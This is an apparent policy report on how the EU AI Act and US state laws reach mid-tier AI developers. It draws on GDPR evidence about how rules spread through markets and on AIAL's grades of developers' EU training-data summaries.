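California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer above it has extra duties as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

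Every developer above the 10^26 compute threshold must publish a short report when it releases a new model of that size and must notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. These developers must also summarise the results of their risk assessments. Smaller companies above the threshold don't face the fines of up to $1 million per violation, which apply only to large frontier developers.

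New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

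These laws reach few mid-tier developers, if any. The main training run for DeepSeek's V3 used about a thirtieth of the compute needed for California's law to apply. IBM's revenue is more than a hundred times the $500 million threshold, but its Granite 4.0 models are far too small to be covered. California counts affiliates' revenue, so LG AI Research couldn't avoid the revenue threshold by being a small part of a large group, but its EXAONE 4.0 is also well below the compute threshold. A start-up such as Moonshot might cross the compute threshold with a future model while its revenue is still under $500 million. In California, it would then have to provide a release report and incident notices, but no safety framework.

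So the American laws require little change from a mid-tier developer that wants to sell in those states. The EU's Act is a much more important market-access rule for these companies.

### Should smaller developers be exempt?

The first argument for sparing smaller developers is cost. The Future Society's figures for safety evaluation add up to about €463,500 per model. If a company released three models a year, evaluating them would take about 7% of its turnover if that turnover were €20 million, but 0.014% if it were €10 billion.

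That gap also raises a concern about competition. If only the richest developers, most of them American, can afford to comply, customers will have fewer suppliers. Slaughter and May says that the rules on general-purpose models "nearly derailed the whole process" of passing the Act because of fears that they would harm European developers like Mistral.

Defenders of an exemption also argue that a model behind the frontier poses less risk because it is less likely to enable an entirely new kind of attack. By the time a mid-tier developer's model reaches a given level of ability, the leading companies have usually tested models at that level, and banks and hospitals have had some time to prepare.

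Those who want wider coverage reply that harm depends on what a model can do, whatever its developer earned or spent. Slaughter and May gives the example of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" model's output. Under the Commission's guidelines, the teacher's training compute doesn't count towards the student's total. By the usual rule of thumb, training a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would use about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a fourteenth of the EU's threshold, however capable its teacher was. Specialised models, such as one that only finds flaws in software, could also be dangerous, but they can't enter the systemic-risk tier because they aren't general-purpose.

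DeepSeek's R1 had already come close to the frontier with far less compute than the threshold. If regulators thought a frontier model needed safety testing in September, an open-weight model that matches it in December seems to need it too. The earlier tests help only partly, because they don't show whether the new model's own safeguards work.

The case for an exemption is stronger for some practices than for others. Any company that can afford to train a model should be able to pay for the documents. Evaluation is a real burden for a small developer, but exempting developers from it also gives up the most safety. The Commission could reduce this problem by designating capable models below the compute threshold, or by replacing the threshold with one that tracks ability more closely, as Article 51 lets it do. It could also get access to such a model and pay for the tests itself, much as CAISI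 tested V4 for the US government. That would spare the developer most of the cost, but the results would usually come after release, when it is too late to recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Who has to do what

The table shows which developers each law binds. "Large" means a developer that the state law classes as a large frontier developer.

| Practice | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
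|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | All providers of general-purpose models; open-source models below the systemic-risk tier need only the copyright policy and public summary | Release report: all above 10^26 FLOP. Safety framework: large only | Large only | Large only |
| Safety evaluation | Systemic-risk models only | Large only, under the developer's own framework | Large only, under the developer's own framework | Large only, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
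| Incident reporting | Systemic-risk models only | All above 10^26 FLOP | Large only | Frontier developers only |

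## What did the GDPR show about rules spreading through markets?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, so there is little history to learn from. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018, long enough for researchers to measure its effects on websites and apps inside and outside Europe. Many lawyers treat it as a leading example of the Brussels Effect.

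The GDPR covers almost anything an organisation does with information about a person, from storing an email address to following someone across websites. The organisation needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent. It must collect no more data than it needs, explain what it does with the data, let people see, correct, delete or transfer what it holds on them, and report data breaches. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The law binds companies based in the EU wherever their users are, as well as foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, gives the example of a Canadian online shop that ships to the EU. The shop must follow the GDPR for its European customers, but it can treat customers in Toronto as Canadian law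 allows.

If the shop gives customers in Toronto the European terms anyway, that is de facto diffusion. It might change only its documents, or it might also change how it handles data. It might instead stop shipping to Europe.

### What privacy policies promised

European websites responded quickly to the GDPR. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling et al., 2018) covered 6,579 popular sites across the 28 EU member states between December 2017 and October 2018. When the law took effect, 84.5% of the sites had a privacy policy, and 72.6% of those with an existing policy had updated it close to the date. Notices about cookies, the small files that let a site or an advertiser recognise the same browser later, appeared on 62.1% of the sites.

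Privacy policies changed outside Europe too, though less. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) compared old and new versions of 6,278 English-language policies, a little under half from sites popular in EU countries and the rest from a worldwide set. The European policies grew by 35% in word count and the worldwide ones by 25%. Both sets improved much less than they grew. The researchers automatically checked the policies against seven requirements. On average, 15.1% of the European policies improved on a given requirement and 10.3% got worse, compared with 10.7% and 7.1% of the worldwide ones.

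The worldwide set is weak evidence of diffusion because it included some European sites, such as the *Times of Malta*, and many others that had to comply for their European visitors. A longer policy on an American site may also give Americans nothing new.

Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) tested that possibility by tracking the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these sites, 357 were among the most visited in the United States and had no EU-based operator. Coders checked the policies of 150 of those 357 against nine GDPR requirements, such as the right to have data deleted, and recorded whether each promise covered everyone or only Europeans. In October 2018, 52 of the 150 sites promised European visitors most of the nine, and only 10 promised Americans the same. The average site met 2.98 requirements for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans.

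Companies separated users in Europe from users elsewhere in several ways. Amazon rewrote its European policies but left its American one unchanged. Pinterest showed everyone the same text but reserved certain rights for users in Europe. In April 2018 Airbnb offered to erase any user's personal information on request, but in January 2019 it changed the policy to offer full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". Anyone who had checked only the 2018 policy would have counted Airbnb as a case of the GDPR's rules spreading beyond Europe.

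*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) found that 75% of the companies it studied used the same privacy policy on their American and European sites. This seems to contradict the earlier results, but a shared policy can contain two sets of rights, as Pinterest's does. A company can save money this way, because writing one policy for everybody is cheap, while honouring deletion requests from Americans adds a cost for each request.

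The researchers also disagree about why some companies extended the rights. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis think their results fit the usual explanation, that complying with different standards in different parts of a company is expensive. Frankenreiter doubts that this is the main reason, because smaller sites should then have extended the rights more often, since a large company can more easily pay for a system that keeps Americans' data separate. But among the 70 American sites that strengthened their policies, the larger ones were more likely to treat everyone alike. In Frankenreiter's model, a shopping site with 22 million monthly visitors has a 23.5% chance of doing so, and one with 113 million has a 40.2% chance. A site's share of European visitors made no clear difference.

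Dating and adult sites were the most likely, at 80.6% for the smaller size. Frankenreiter suggests that their customers care more than most about privacy, and that the largest companies may have hoped to prevent new American laws. Both explanations are plausible, but 70 sites is a small sample and a site with 22 million visitors a month is not a small business, so the study provides little evidence of what a start-up would do.

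### What happened to tracking

Privacy policies may not reflect changes in what a company does. Tracking is easier to observe. When a web page loads, the visitor's browser often also contacts other companies' servers, which supply advertisements, videos or visitor statistics and can collect data about the visitor. Researchers can count these contacts from outside the company.

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) studied 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They grouped the sites by where the company was based and whether it had an EU audience, and estimated how much the number of outside domains the sites loaded content from dropped when the GDPR took effect.

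| Company's location | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes, for users in the EU | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Sites with neither a base nor an audience in the EU changed the least, but the law did not require them to change at all. Some may have been unsure of this, since regulators and courts had not yet settled how to tell whether a foreign site was targeting Europeans.

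The figures for foreign companies with a European audience may be better evidence of diffusion. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, point out that the data come from visits made as an American user. The GDPR didn't protect American users on a foreign company's site, yet these sites cut their outside contacts by 4.5% on such visits.

Peukert and colleagues had no group of websites that the GDPR could not have affected, so they relied on the timing of the drop. They considered whether Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke two months earlier, could explain it, but contacts with other companies' servers also fell. The way the data were collected is a more serious problem. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) points out that the automated browser never accepts a consent notice, so it misses any tracker that loads only after the visitor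 clicks "accept". The notices therefore probably account for part of the measured drop. A site that shows Americans such a notice has still extended a European practice to them, but it may track those who accept as much as before.

The change didn't last long either. By mid-November 2018, outside contacts were back to their level just before the GDPR on foreign sites with a European audience, and far above it on foreign sites without one. Contacts that set cookies stayed lower for longer on sites the law covered, but had returned to their earlier level by October on sites it didn't cover.

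Less popular sites accounted for most of the change. Among foreign companies with a European audience, sites outside the world's top 1,000 cut their outside contacts by about 4.6%, and those in the top 1,000 by about 1%. Johnson and colleagues, who visited more than 27,000 sites through a connection that made them appear to be in France, found instead that sites with larger audiences cut more. Both results could be right, because a large site can remove trackers for visitors in France and keep them for visitors in America, while a small one may find it easier to make a single change for everyone. Neither study tests this explanation directly, and it doesn't fit well with Frankenreiter's finding that larger sites were more likely to offer everyone the same rights. But removing a tracker takes little work, whereas handling deletion requests from around the world takes staff, so small companies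 may spread tracker removal while large ones spread deletion rights.

In the French data, sites used 15% fewer outside suppliers a week after the GDPR took effect, but the overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018. Only the use of advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely, was still 6% below its earlier level. Sites with a small share of European users cut more than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a company with few European customers risks a lot to serve them. American carmakers with small sales in Japan had little reason to respond to a Japanese subsidy, but a fine based on worldwide revenue may give a similar company a strong reason.

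Websites tended to keep their largest suppliers and drop the smaller ones. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17% in the first week, again temporarily. Peukert and colleagues found that Google gained market share even as it lost business. Johnson and colleagues suggest that customers may expect large suppliers to offer a better product or comply more reliably. The same expectation could hurt mid-tier AI developers, even those that comply fully.

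Weak enforcement probably contributed to the rebound. EU regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Johnson's review counts 1,279 published GDPR fines across all industries by September 2022. Most were for €10,000 or less, and the seven largest were all against Amazon, Meta and Google. A smaller company could reasonably have concluded that it had little to fear.

More recent measurements still show that websites track European visitors much less than others. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) measured website tracking from ten countries. On 525 globally popular sites, visitors in the EU met 50.5% fewer tracker connections, according to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*. If these sites had applied European standards everywhere, there would be no such gap. Smeets, Campobasso and Zannone simulated visits to 535 websites from several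 regions and also found that some sites change their privacy notices to suit the visitor's location.

### Who left

Some companies avoided the law. *Analyzing GDPR Compliance Through the Lens of Privacy Policy* (2019) notes that several services shut down completely and others blocked users in the EU. A service that blocks EU users can keep its existing practices elsewhere.

The best-known estimate of market exit comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, in which Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They concluded that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to disappear and found that the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as steeply, so some of the missing apps would have attracted users.

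Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of those apps itself. In December 2017 it had announced that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard, and it was also removing copies and apps that broke its privacy rules. The number of apps had dropped sharply before the GDPR took effect, including a fall of more than 116,000 in one day. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the GDPR, slightly more than in the period before. Europe also provided less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so a European law is unlikely to have removed a third of the world's Android apps.

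The Oxford reply is convincing about the size of the exit, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Janßen and colleagues found other evidence for one when they surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching a finished app. The survey reached only developers still in business, so it may understate the problem.

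Developers are most likely to withdraw apps that earn little, because the income may not cover the cost of compliance. That matches the four-option model's prediction for a small company with high compliance costs. But a developer in Seoul can avoid the GDPR by blocking European users and still keep its home market, an option German developers don't have. The German survey is therefore better evidence of how heavy the burden was on small developers than of how many foreign ones would leave Europe.

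### Privacy laws in Asia

Governments have passed privacy laws far more readily than they have copied the AI Act. According to Johnson's review, dozens of countries have passed privacy laws since the GDPR, including Brazil and China.

The GDPR gives other countries a reason to adopt similar laws, because it restricts the transfer of personal data out of Europe. If the European Commission decides that a country's protection is "adequate", companies can send data there freely. Otherwise they need another arrangement, such as Commission-approved contract terms. Japan obtained an adequacy decision in 2019 and South Korea in 2021. Johnson cites a study that associates adequacy with 6% to 14% more digital trade, but that result mainly reflects decisions about the United States, so it gives little idea of what Japan or South Korea gained.

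To secure its decision, Japan adopted supplementary rules that give extra protection to data transferred from the EU, but not to data that Japanese companies collect from customers at home. A government can keep a European standard separate from its domestic one, much as Pinterest did with its users.

Other Asian laws are harder to explain by adequacy. Like the GDPR, China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law gives people rights over their data and applies to foreign companies that serve people in China. But China has no adequacy decision, and the law's strict controls on sending data abroad come more from Beijing's concern with national security. Thailand's 2019 law closely follows the GDPR, but Thailand has no adequacy decision either. India's 2023 law is much shorter than the GDPR and omits the right to move one's data to another company.

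How much of this the EU caused is disputed. Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, challenges the view that the EU acts as the world's "privacy cop" and imposes its law through market power alone. Japan's case supports this challenge because its government negotiated with the Commission over a specific benefit.

Some of the resemblance between these laws also comes from older sources. In 1981 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened a data-protection treaty called Convention 108 for signature. Countries that join must write basic principles into national law, such as collecting data for a stated purpose and letting people correct it. Countries outside Europe can join too. A legislature could have taken those principles from the treaty or from one of the many national laws that already contained them. But none of these five Asian countries had joined the treaty when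 it passed its law, so any influence from the treaty was indirect.

The EU's influence is clearest in Japan and South Korea and weakest in China, which borrowed European ideas for its own purposes. *The GDPR and International Trade* (2025), an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, credits the GDPR with shaping privacy standards worldwide. It also concludes that the regulation has hurt the EU's trade and productivity, and proposes revising it.

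The AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision. If South Korea copied the Act word for word, Korean developers would still have to meet every European duty themselves. That may be one reason so few governments have followed it.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Like the GDPR, the AI Act applies to foreign companies, ties the maximum fine to worldwide turnover and gave companies a long time to prepare before regulators could fine them. So AI developers may well change their documents before they change their conduct.

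The largest difference is what the rules apply to. The GDPR protects people, and a website can usually tell a visitor's country from their internet address, so it can load fewer trackers in Madrid than in Chicago. A developer trains a model once, before it has any users, and then uses the same weights to serve people in both cities.

Extending privacy rights also costs a company more with each additional user. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that the price of an online advertisement falls by half when the advertiser can't use cookies to identify the viewer. An American site that gave all its visitors European terms could lose a large part of its income. A safety evaluation costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or ten million, and a developer loses no revenue by letting customers outside Europe benefit from the results. So the privacy studies probably understate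 how far documentation and testing would carry over to other markets once a developer decides to sell a model in Europe.

They are a better guide to the services that developers build around their models, since a chatbot's operator can detect a user's location as easily as a website can. Airbnb's reversal is a warning that a developer can give all its users a European feature, such as an opt-out, and then withdraw it outside Europe at any time.

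AI is also much harder to study statistically. Peukert and colleagues could detect a 2.2% change partly because they had data on more than 68,000 websites that the law didn't cover. AIAL's list of training-content summaries had 80 entries in December 2026, and many developers release only a few models a year. With numbers that small, most of the evidence has to come from what individual companies published, when, and for which models.

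## Have mid-tier developers published the documentation Europe requires?

Many mid-tier developers have published the documentation, but usually late and with little detail. Outsiders can check only the training-content summary, since developers don't have to publish the other documents. Hardly any large developer published a summary for most of the year between August 2025, when the duty to publish one began, and the start of enforcement.

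### From five summaries to eighty

No official register of summaries exists. Maynard points out in *EU AI Act training transparency* that each provider publishes its own wherever it likes, so finding out who has published takes research. AIAL, the Dublin lab that grades the summaries, has done the fullest search so far.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for public summaries using search engines and AI chatbots, then checked model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports by hand. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summaries from any of them. An index of open-source models led them to other developers, and by 12 January 2026 they had five summaries. Four came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the image-generation company Bria AI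 and SpeakLeash, a Polish open collaboration. The fifth was a "Data Summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4. It resembled the EU template but didn't mention the AI Act, so Microsoft may not have intended it as a public summary.

The count reached 39 on 7 August and 80 by early December. These are counts of documents, and companies differ in how many models they cover in each one. Mistral publishes a separate summary for each model, whereas Google has used one for a whole family. Microsoft accounts for 20 of the 80, Anthropic for nine and OpenAI for seven. Ten of Microsoft's cover older Phi models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2 from 2023, whose summaries are not due until August 2027.

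The number of providers rose less, from five to 28, which is about sixfold rather than sixteenfold. Ten of the 28 are European and four are Chinese. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider in August, and ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have since joined it. Excluding OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and six other large American companies (Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Adobe and xAI) leaves 33 summaries from 19 providers. Those 19 still include Poland's digital ministry, which isn't a company, and ByteDance and Tencent, which are large.

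Mistral, Cohere and DeepSeek have each published at least one summary. AIAL has found none from IBM, Moonshot or LG AI Research.

### How the lab grades a summary

The lab also grades the content of each form, because a simple count would include forms that are nearly empty. It has broken the EU template down into 242 questions, which it calls metrics. For example, the template's single field for the provider's name and contact details becomes four questions: whether the name is given, whether a reader can trace it to a particular organisation, whether contact details are given, and whether they are more specific than a general address.

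An evaluator gives each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. Each question also has a weight from 1 to 25, according to how much the lab thinks the information matters. In outline, the score is

score = 100 × Σ(weight × mark) ÷ Σ(weight)

where the sums run over the questions that apply to the model. If a summary faced only two questions, with weights of 25 and 1, answering the first alone would earn 96% and answering the second alone would earn 4%.

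The AI Accountability Lab scores every summary on transparency (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) and usefulness (how easily people can find, open and understand the information). Its *Methodology* sets grades from D, which starts at 25%, to A+, which starts at 95%. In the January assessment, the Swiss model Apertus scored 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness, while Phi-4 scored 33.3% and 24.5%. When asked whether it had trained Phi-4 on public data, Microsoft had answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

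The grades have limits. The lab chose the weights itself, and it assumes that what a developer writes is correct unless the summary contradicts itself, so a complete but false summary could earn an A+. It also treats the template's optional fields as mandatory, to reward developers that volunteer more, so a summary can lose marks without breaking the law. Because the lab skips questions that don't apply, a developer with simple data has fewer to answer. Bria AI, for example, trained its model only on licensed material, for which the template asks relatively little. One person scores each summary and another checks the result, which is weaker than having two people score it separately.

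A low grade is thus a reason for a regulator to look more closely at a summary, but it doesn't establish a breach.

### Small open projects do best

The table shows grades for selected developers outside the frontier. "Missing" is the number of models for which the lab thinks a summary is needed but could not find one.

| Developer | Summaries found | Missing | Transparency | Usefulness | Signed the Code of Practice? |
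|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | 0 | A to A+ | A+ | Yes |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | 0 | B+ to A | A+ | No |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | 0 | A | B+ to A+ | Not in its own name |
| Aleph Alpha | 1 | 0 | A+ | C+ | Yes |
| MiniMax | 2 (1 graded) | 0 | C+ | C | No |
| Tencent | 1 | 0 | C+ | C | No |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 | C | C | Yes |
| Cohere | 1 | 3 | C | C | Yes |
| ByteDance | 4 | 0 | C | D to D+ | No |
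| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | D+ | D+ | No |
| IBM | 0 | 4 | – | – | Yes |

A shortage of lawyers doesn't seem to explain poor summaries. Fifteen of the 64 graded summaries earned a B or better for transparency. Only one of those came from a large company, NVIDIA, and the other 14 came from small developers and public or non-profit projects, most of them European. OpenAI has far more money than any of these smaller developers and projects, but all six of its graded summaries got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Mistral's grades, all Cs, are about as good as OpenAI's.

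How fully a developer documents its training data probably depends more on what it has to hide than on its size. The Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France set out to build open models, so describing their data is part of the work. A company that has trained on large amounts of copyrighted web text has more reason to be vague. In August, AIAL found that no provider had named the websites it collected from, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. Mistral hadn't named its crawler, the program that collects pages for it, and website owners need the name to block it.

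These gaps undermine the summary's main purpose of helping rights holders find out whether a developer used their work. A newspaper can learn from Mistral's summaries what kinds of data the company uses, but it would struggle to learn whether that data includes its own articles.

Feedback from the lab doesn't seem to have raised standards so far. By the time the January assessment came out, only the Apertus team had replied to the lab's questions, and it promised to take the comments into account. The team's next summary, for Apertus v1.5, got a B+ for transparency, one grade lower than its first.

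### Who is on the missing list

In December, AIAL listed 46 models for which it could find no summary. Google had 14 of them, Anthropic had six, and IBM, OpenAI and the German image-model company Black Forest Labs had four each. Cohere and the Italian developer Almawave had three each, Mistral and WRITER had two each, and Amazon, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Bria AI had one each.

All 13 of these companies have signed the Code of Practice. This is more likely to reflect how the lab chose which models to check than lower compliance among signatories. The lab hasn't explained how it draws up the list, and in January it gave priority to prominent signatories. The list includes no models from non-signatories, which would be unlikely if the lab had checked all developers equally.

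So a developer's absence from the list doesn't show that it has published a summary. Alibaba and Moonshot appear neither among the developers with summaries nor among those missing one, but in August AIAL had named both as Chinese companies with recent models and no summary that it could find. That is some evidence that they lacked summaries, at least as of August. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, is also in neither group, and the August post didn't name it, so there is no evidence either way about its summary.

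The list may also include models that don't need their own summary, since one summary can cover several versions of a model that don't differ significantly. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is built on Luna, one summary might be enough. The lab counted them separately because both are leading models that probably fall in the systemic-risk tier. Similar doubts could apply to Cohere's and IBM's smaller models, though IBM hasn't published a summary for any version of Granite, so none could cover the rest.

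### The first letters from the AI Office

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The article describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". The office asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their heavier duties.

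The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received an information request, according to an AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, but a spokesman said they are in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission.

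Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission chose some of the recipients of its letters because they had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions about copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, cites the news agency Agence Europe as reporting that the letters went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

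Mid-tier developers can't count on going unnoticed by the AI Office, which was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic and used its letters largely to reach other companies. Only 22 companies had signed any part of the Code by September, so at least nine of the recipients were non-signatories.

A letter does not lead directly to a fine. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request, and it risks a penalty if it ignores that one too. The Commission can also fine a company for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers. Before ordering changes, the Commission normally lets the developer offer its own commitments.

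In October the detailed procedure for fines was still a draft. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine and that any of six investigative steps would restart this period, up to a maximum of ten years. A developer would therefore find it hard to escape a fine by stalling. In November, according to Uuk, The Future Society and other groups were still urging EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, market removals and fines.

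The training-content summary takes little work to produce, though, so even a small threat may be enough to get a developer to publish it. A developer that receives a letter from the AI Office also learns that the regulator knows about the gap. Customers can apply pressure too, because the office has opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report its provider, along with tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

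### Why did the number rise?

Developers may not have changed their behaviour as much as the rise from five summaries to 80 suggests. The lab has had longer to look, and it has found some documents almost by accident. Its researchers had to follow several links to reach OpenAI's summaries, which were on a general help page about the AI Act.

Wider searching can't explain all of the increase, because the lab had already looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI in January and found none. By December it had found 28 from these six companies, with at least two from each. The lab may have missed a few in January, but Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that month that they were still working out what the rules required. In March, Pandit and Gahntz's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* still criticised the big developers for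 failing to publish.

New models account for some of the increase, since a company that releases more models must publish more summaries. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came out after the August count. But several summaries cover models that had already been on sale for months. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticized Google in December 2025 for releasing Gemini 3, and Mistral for releasing its 3-series, without a meaningful summary. Gemini 3 Pro now has one, and so do four models in Mistral's series. Mistral evidently wrote those four summaries late, so new releases can't explain them.

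Companies might also have copied one another. Once a few large developers had published, others could see what a summary looked like and had less reason to fear being the only one to disclose. The grades offer some support for this. Meta's three summaries, three of ByteDance's four and most of Anthropic's have a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. But lawyers in different companies could have decided independently to reveal as little as the template allows. Few of the later summaries come near the Apertus summary, which Blankvoort and colleagues had recommended in January as an example to follow, so if developers were looking for a model to copy, they didn't choose the best one.

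Another possible cause is California's AB 2013, though it may only have made the EU summaries easier to write. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) explains that the law requires developers to post high-level summaries of the datasets behind generative AI systems. A company that had prepared one for California could reuse much of the work for the EU. But the timing fits poorly, because the requirement took effect in January 2026 and the lab found nothing from the leading developers that month. The California law also doesn't require anyone to use the EU's template.

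The start of enforcement seems to best explain when developers published their summaries. If the legal duty alone had been enough, more large developers would have published by January, five months after it took effect. Most waited until the months before the Commission could fine them, and 39 summaries were available five days after it gained that power.

The increase since August is harder to interpret, because it includes Microsoft's old Phi models and several new releases. In August AIAL named the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Tencent among the companies without a summary. Later that month the Commission wrote to companies that had not published one, including some in Asia. By December DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance all had summaries. The letters may well have prompted them, but it isn't publicly known which companies received one, and AIAL may have missed an earlier summary from DeepSeek.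 MiniMax certainly published before then. Moonshot and Alibaba had the same reason to act but, as far as AIAL can tell, still haven't published a summary.

All this concerns compliance in Europe. The lab's list doesn't record where each model is offered, so it can't show whether any developer has written a summary for a model that isn't available there. Microsoft's summaries for old Phi models come closest to going beyond what the rules currently require, but the rules will require them in 2027 if Microsoft still offers those models in the EU.

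### Does signing the Code make a difference?

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code of Practice. Besides Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, they were:

- from Europe: Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral and Pleias;
- from elsewhere: Bria AI, Cohere, IBM, ServiceNow and WRITER;
- two little-known signatories, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo.

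xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, and neither did any of the well-known Chinese or Korean developers.

Signing the Code doesn't ensure that a company will publish a summary. The lab could find at least one summary for 13 of the 21 signatories, or 14 if OpenLLM France's counts for LINAGORA, which leads it. IBM, Almawave, ServiceNow and WRITER have models on the missing list and no summaries. Companies don't need to sign in order to publish, since 15 of the 28 providers with a summary have not signed the whole Code in their own name. They include Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, which had refused to sign the transparency chapter.

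A broader measure of openness also provides little evidence that the Code has improved disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from the sources of their data to their rules for users. The average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

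Mistral lost 37 points, more than two-thirds of its score. Part of that fall may come from changes in the index, since the researchers replaced many of the indicators in 2025. Mistral also didn't send them a report that year, so they had to collect its information themselves, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Even so, signing the Code didn't make Mistral one of the more open developers.

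Signatories as a group scored slightly higher than the rest, but their lead was mostly on matters such as usage policies and was much smaller on training data. The comparison also depends heavily on IBM, one of only seven full signatories among the 13 companies. If IBM had scored the overall average instead of 95, the signatories' average would have been almost eight points lower. Wan and colleagues collected their evidence in 2025, so the index mainly shows what companies disclosed before the Commission could fine them.

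That makes it a useful baseline for the summaries that came later. The two highest scorers, IBM and WRITER, are among the companies from which the lab has found no summary. xAI and Midjourney, which had disclosed the least, have both published summaries since. A company's earlier openness is therefore a poor predictor of whether it publishes the summary Europe requires. The fall in the average score also suggests that developers were not becoming more open on their own, and Wan and colleagues did not expect market forces to improve disclosure about training data. Both points strengthen the case that the law, which is backed by fines, prompted many of the summaries.

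Another EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, has attracted far more signatures. The duty it covers has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July and 266 by 18 November. About half of the July signatories were small and recent companies. Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs have signed, as has Meta, but DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and IBM have not.

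The two totals aren't comparable, because the labelling code is open to anyone who provides or uses generative AI. Its signatories include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek news sites, none of which would have reason to sign a code for model developers. Its popularity shows that small organisations will sign a European code when the commitments suit them, but it is weak evidence of how developers document their models.

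Signing the Code of Practice might not lead to more public disclosure, because the summary is a separate legal duty with its own template. A developer could fully complete the Code's Model Documentation Form without publishing anything new.

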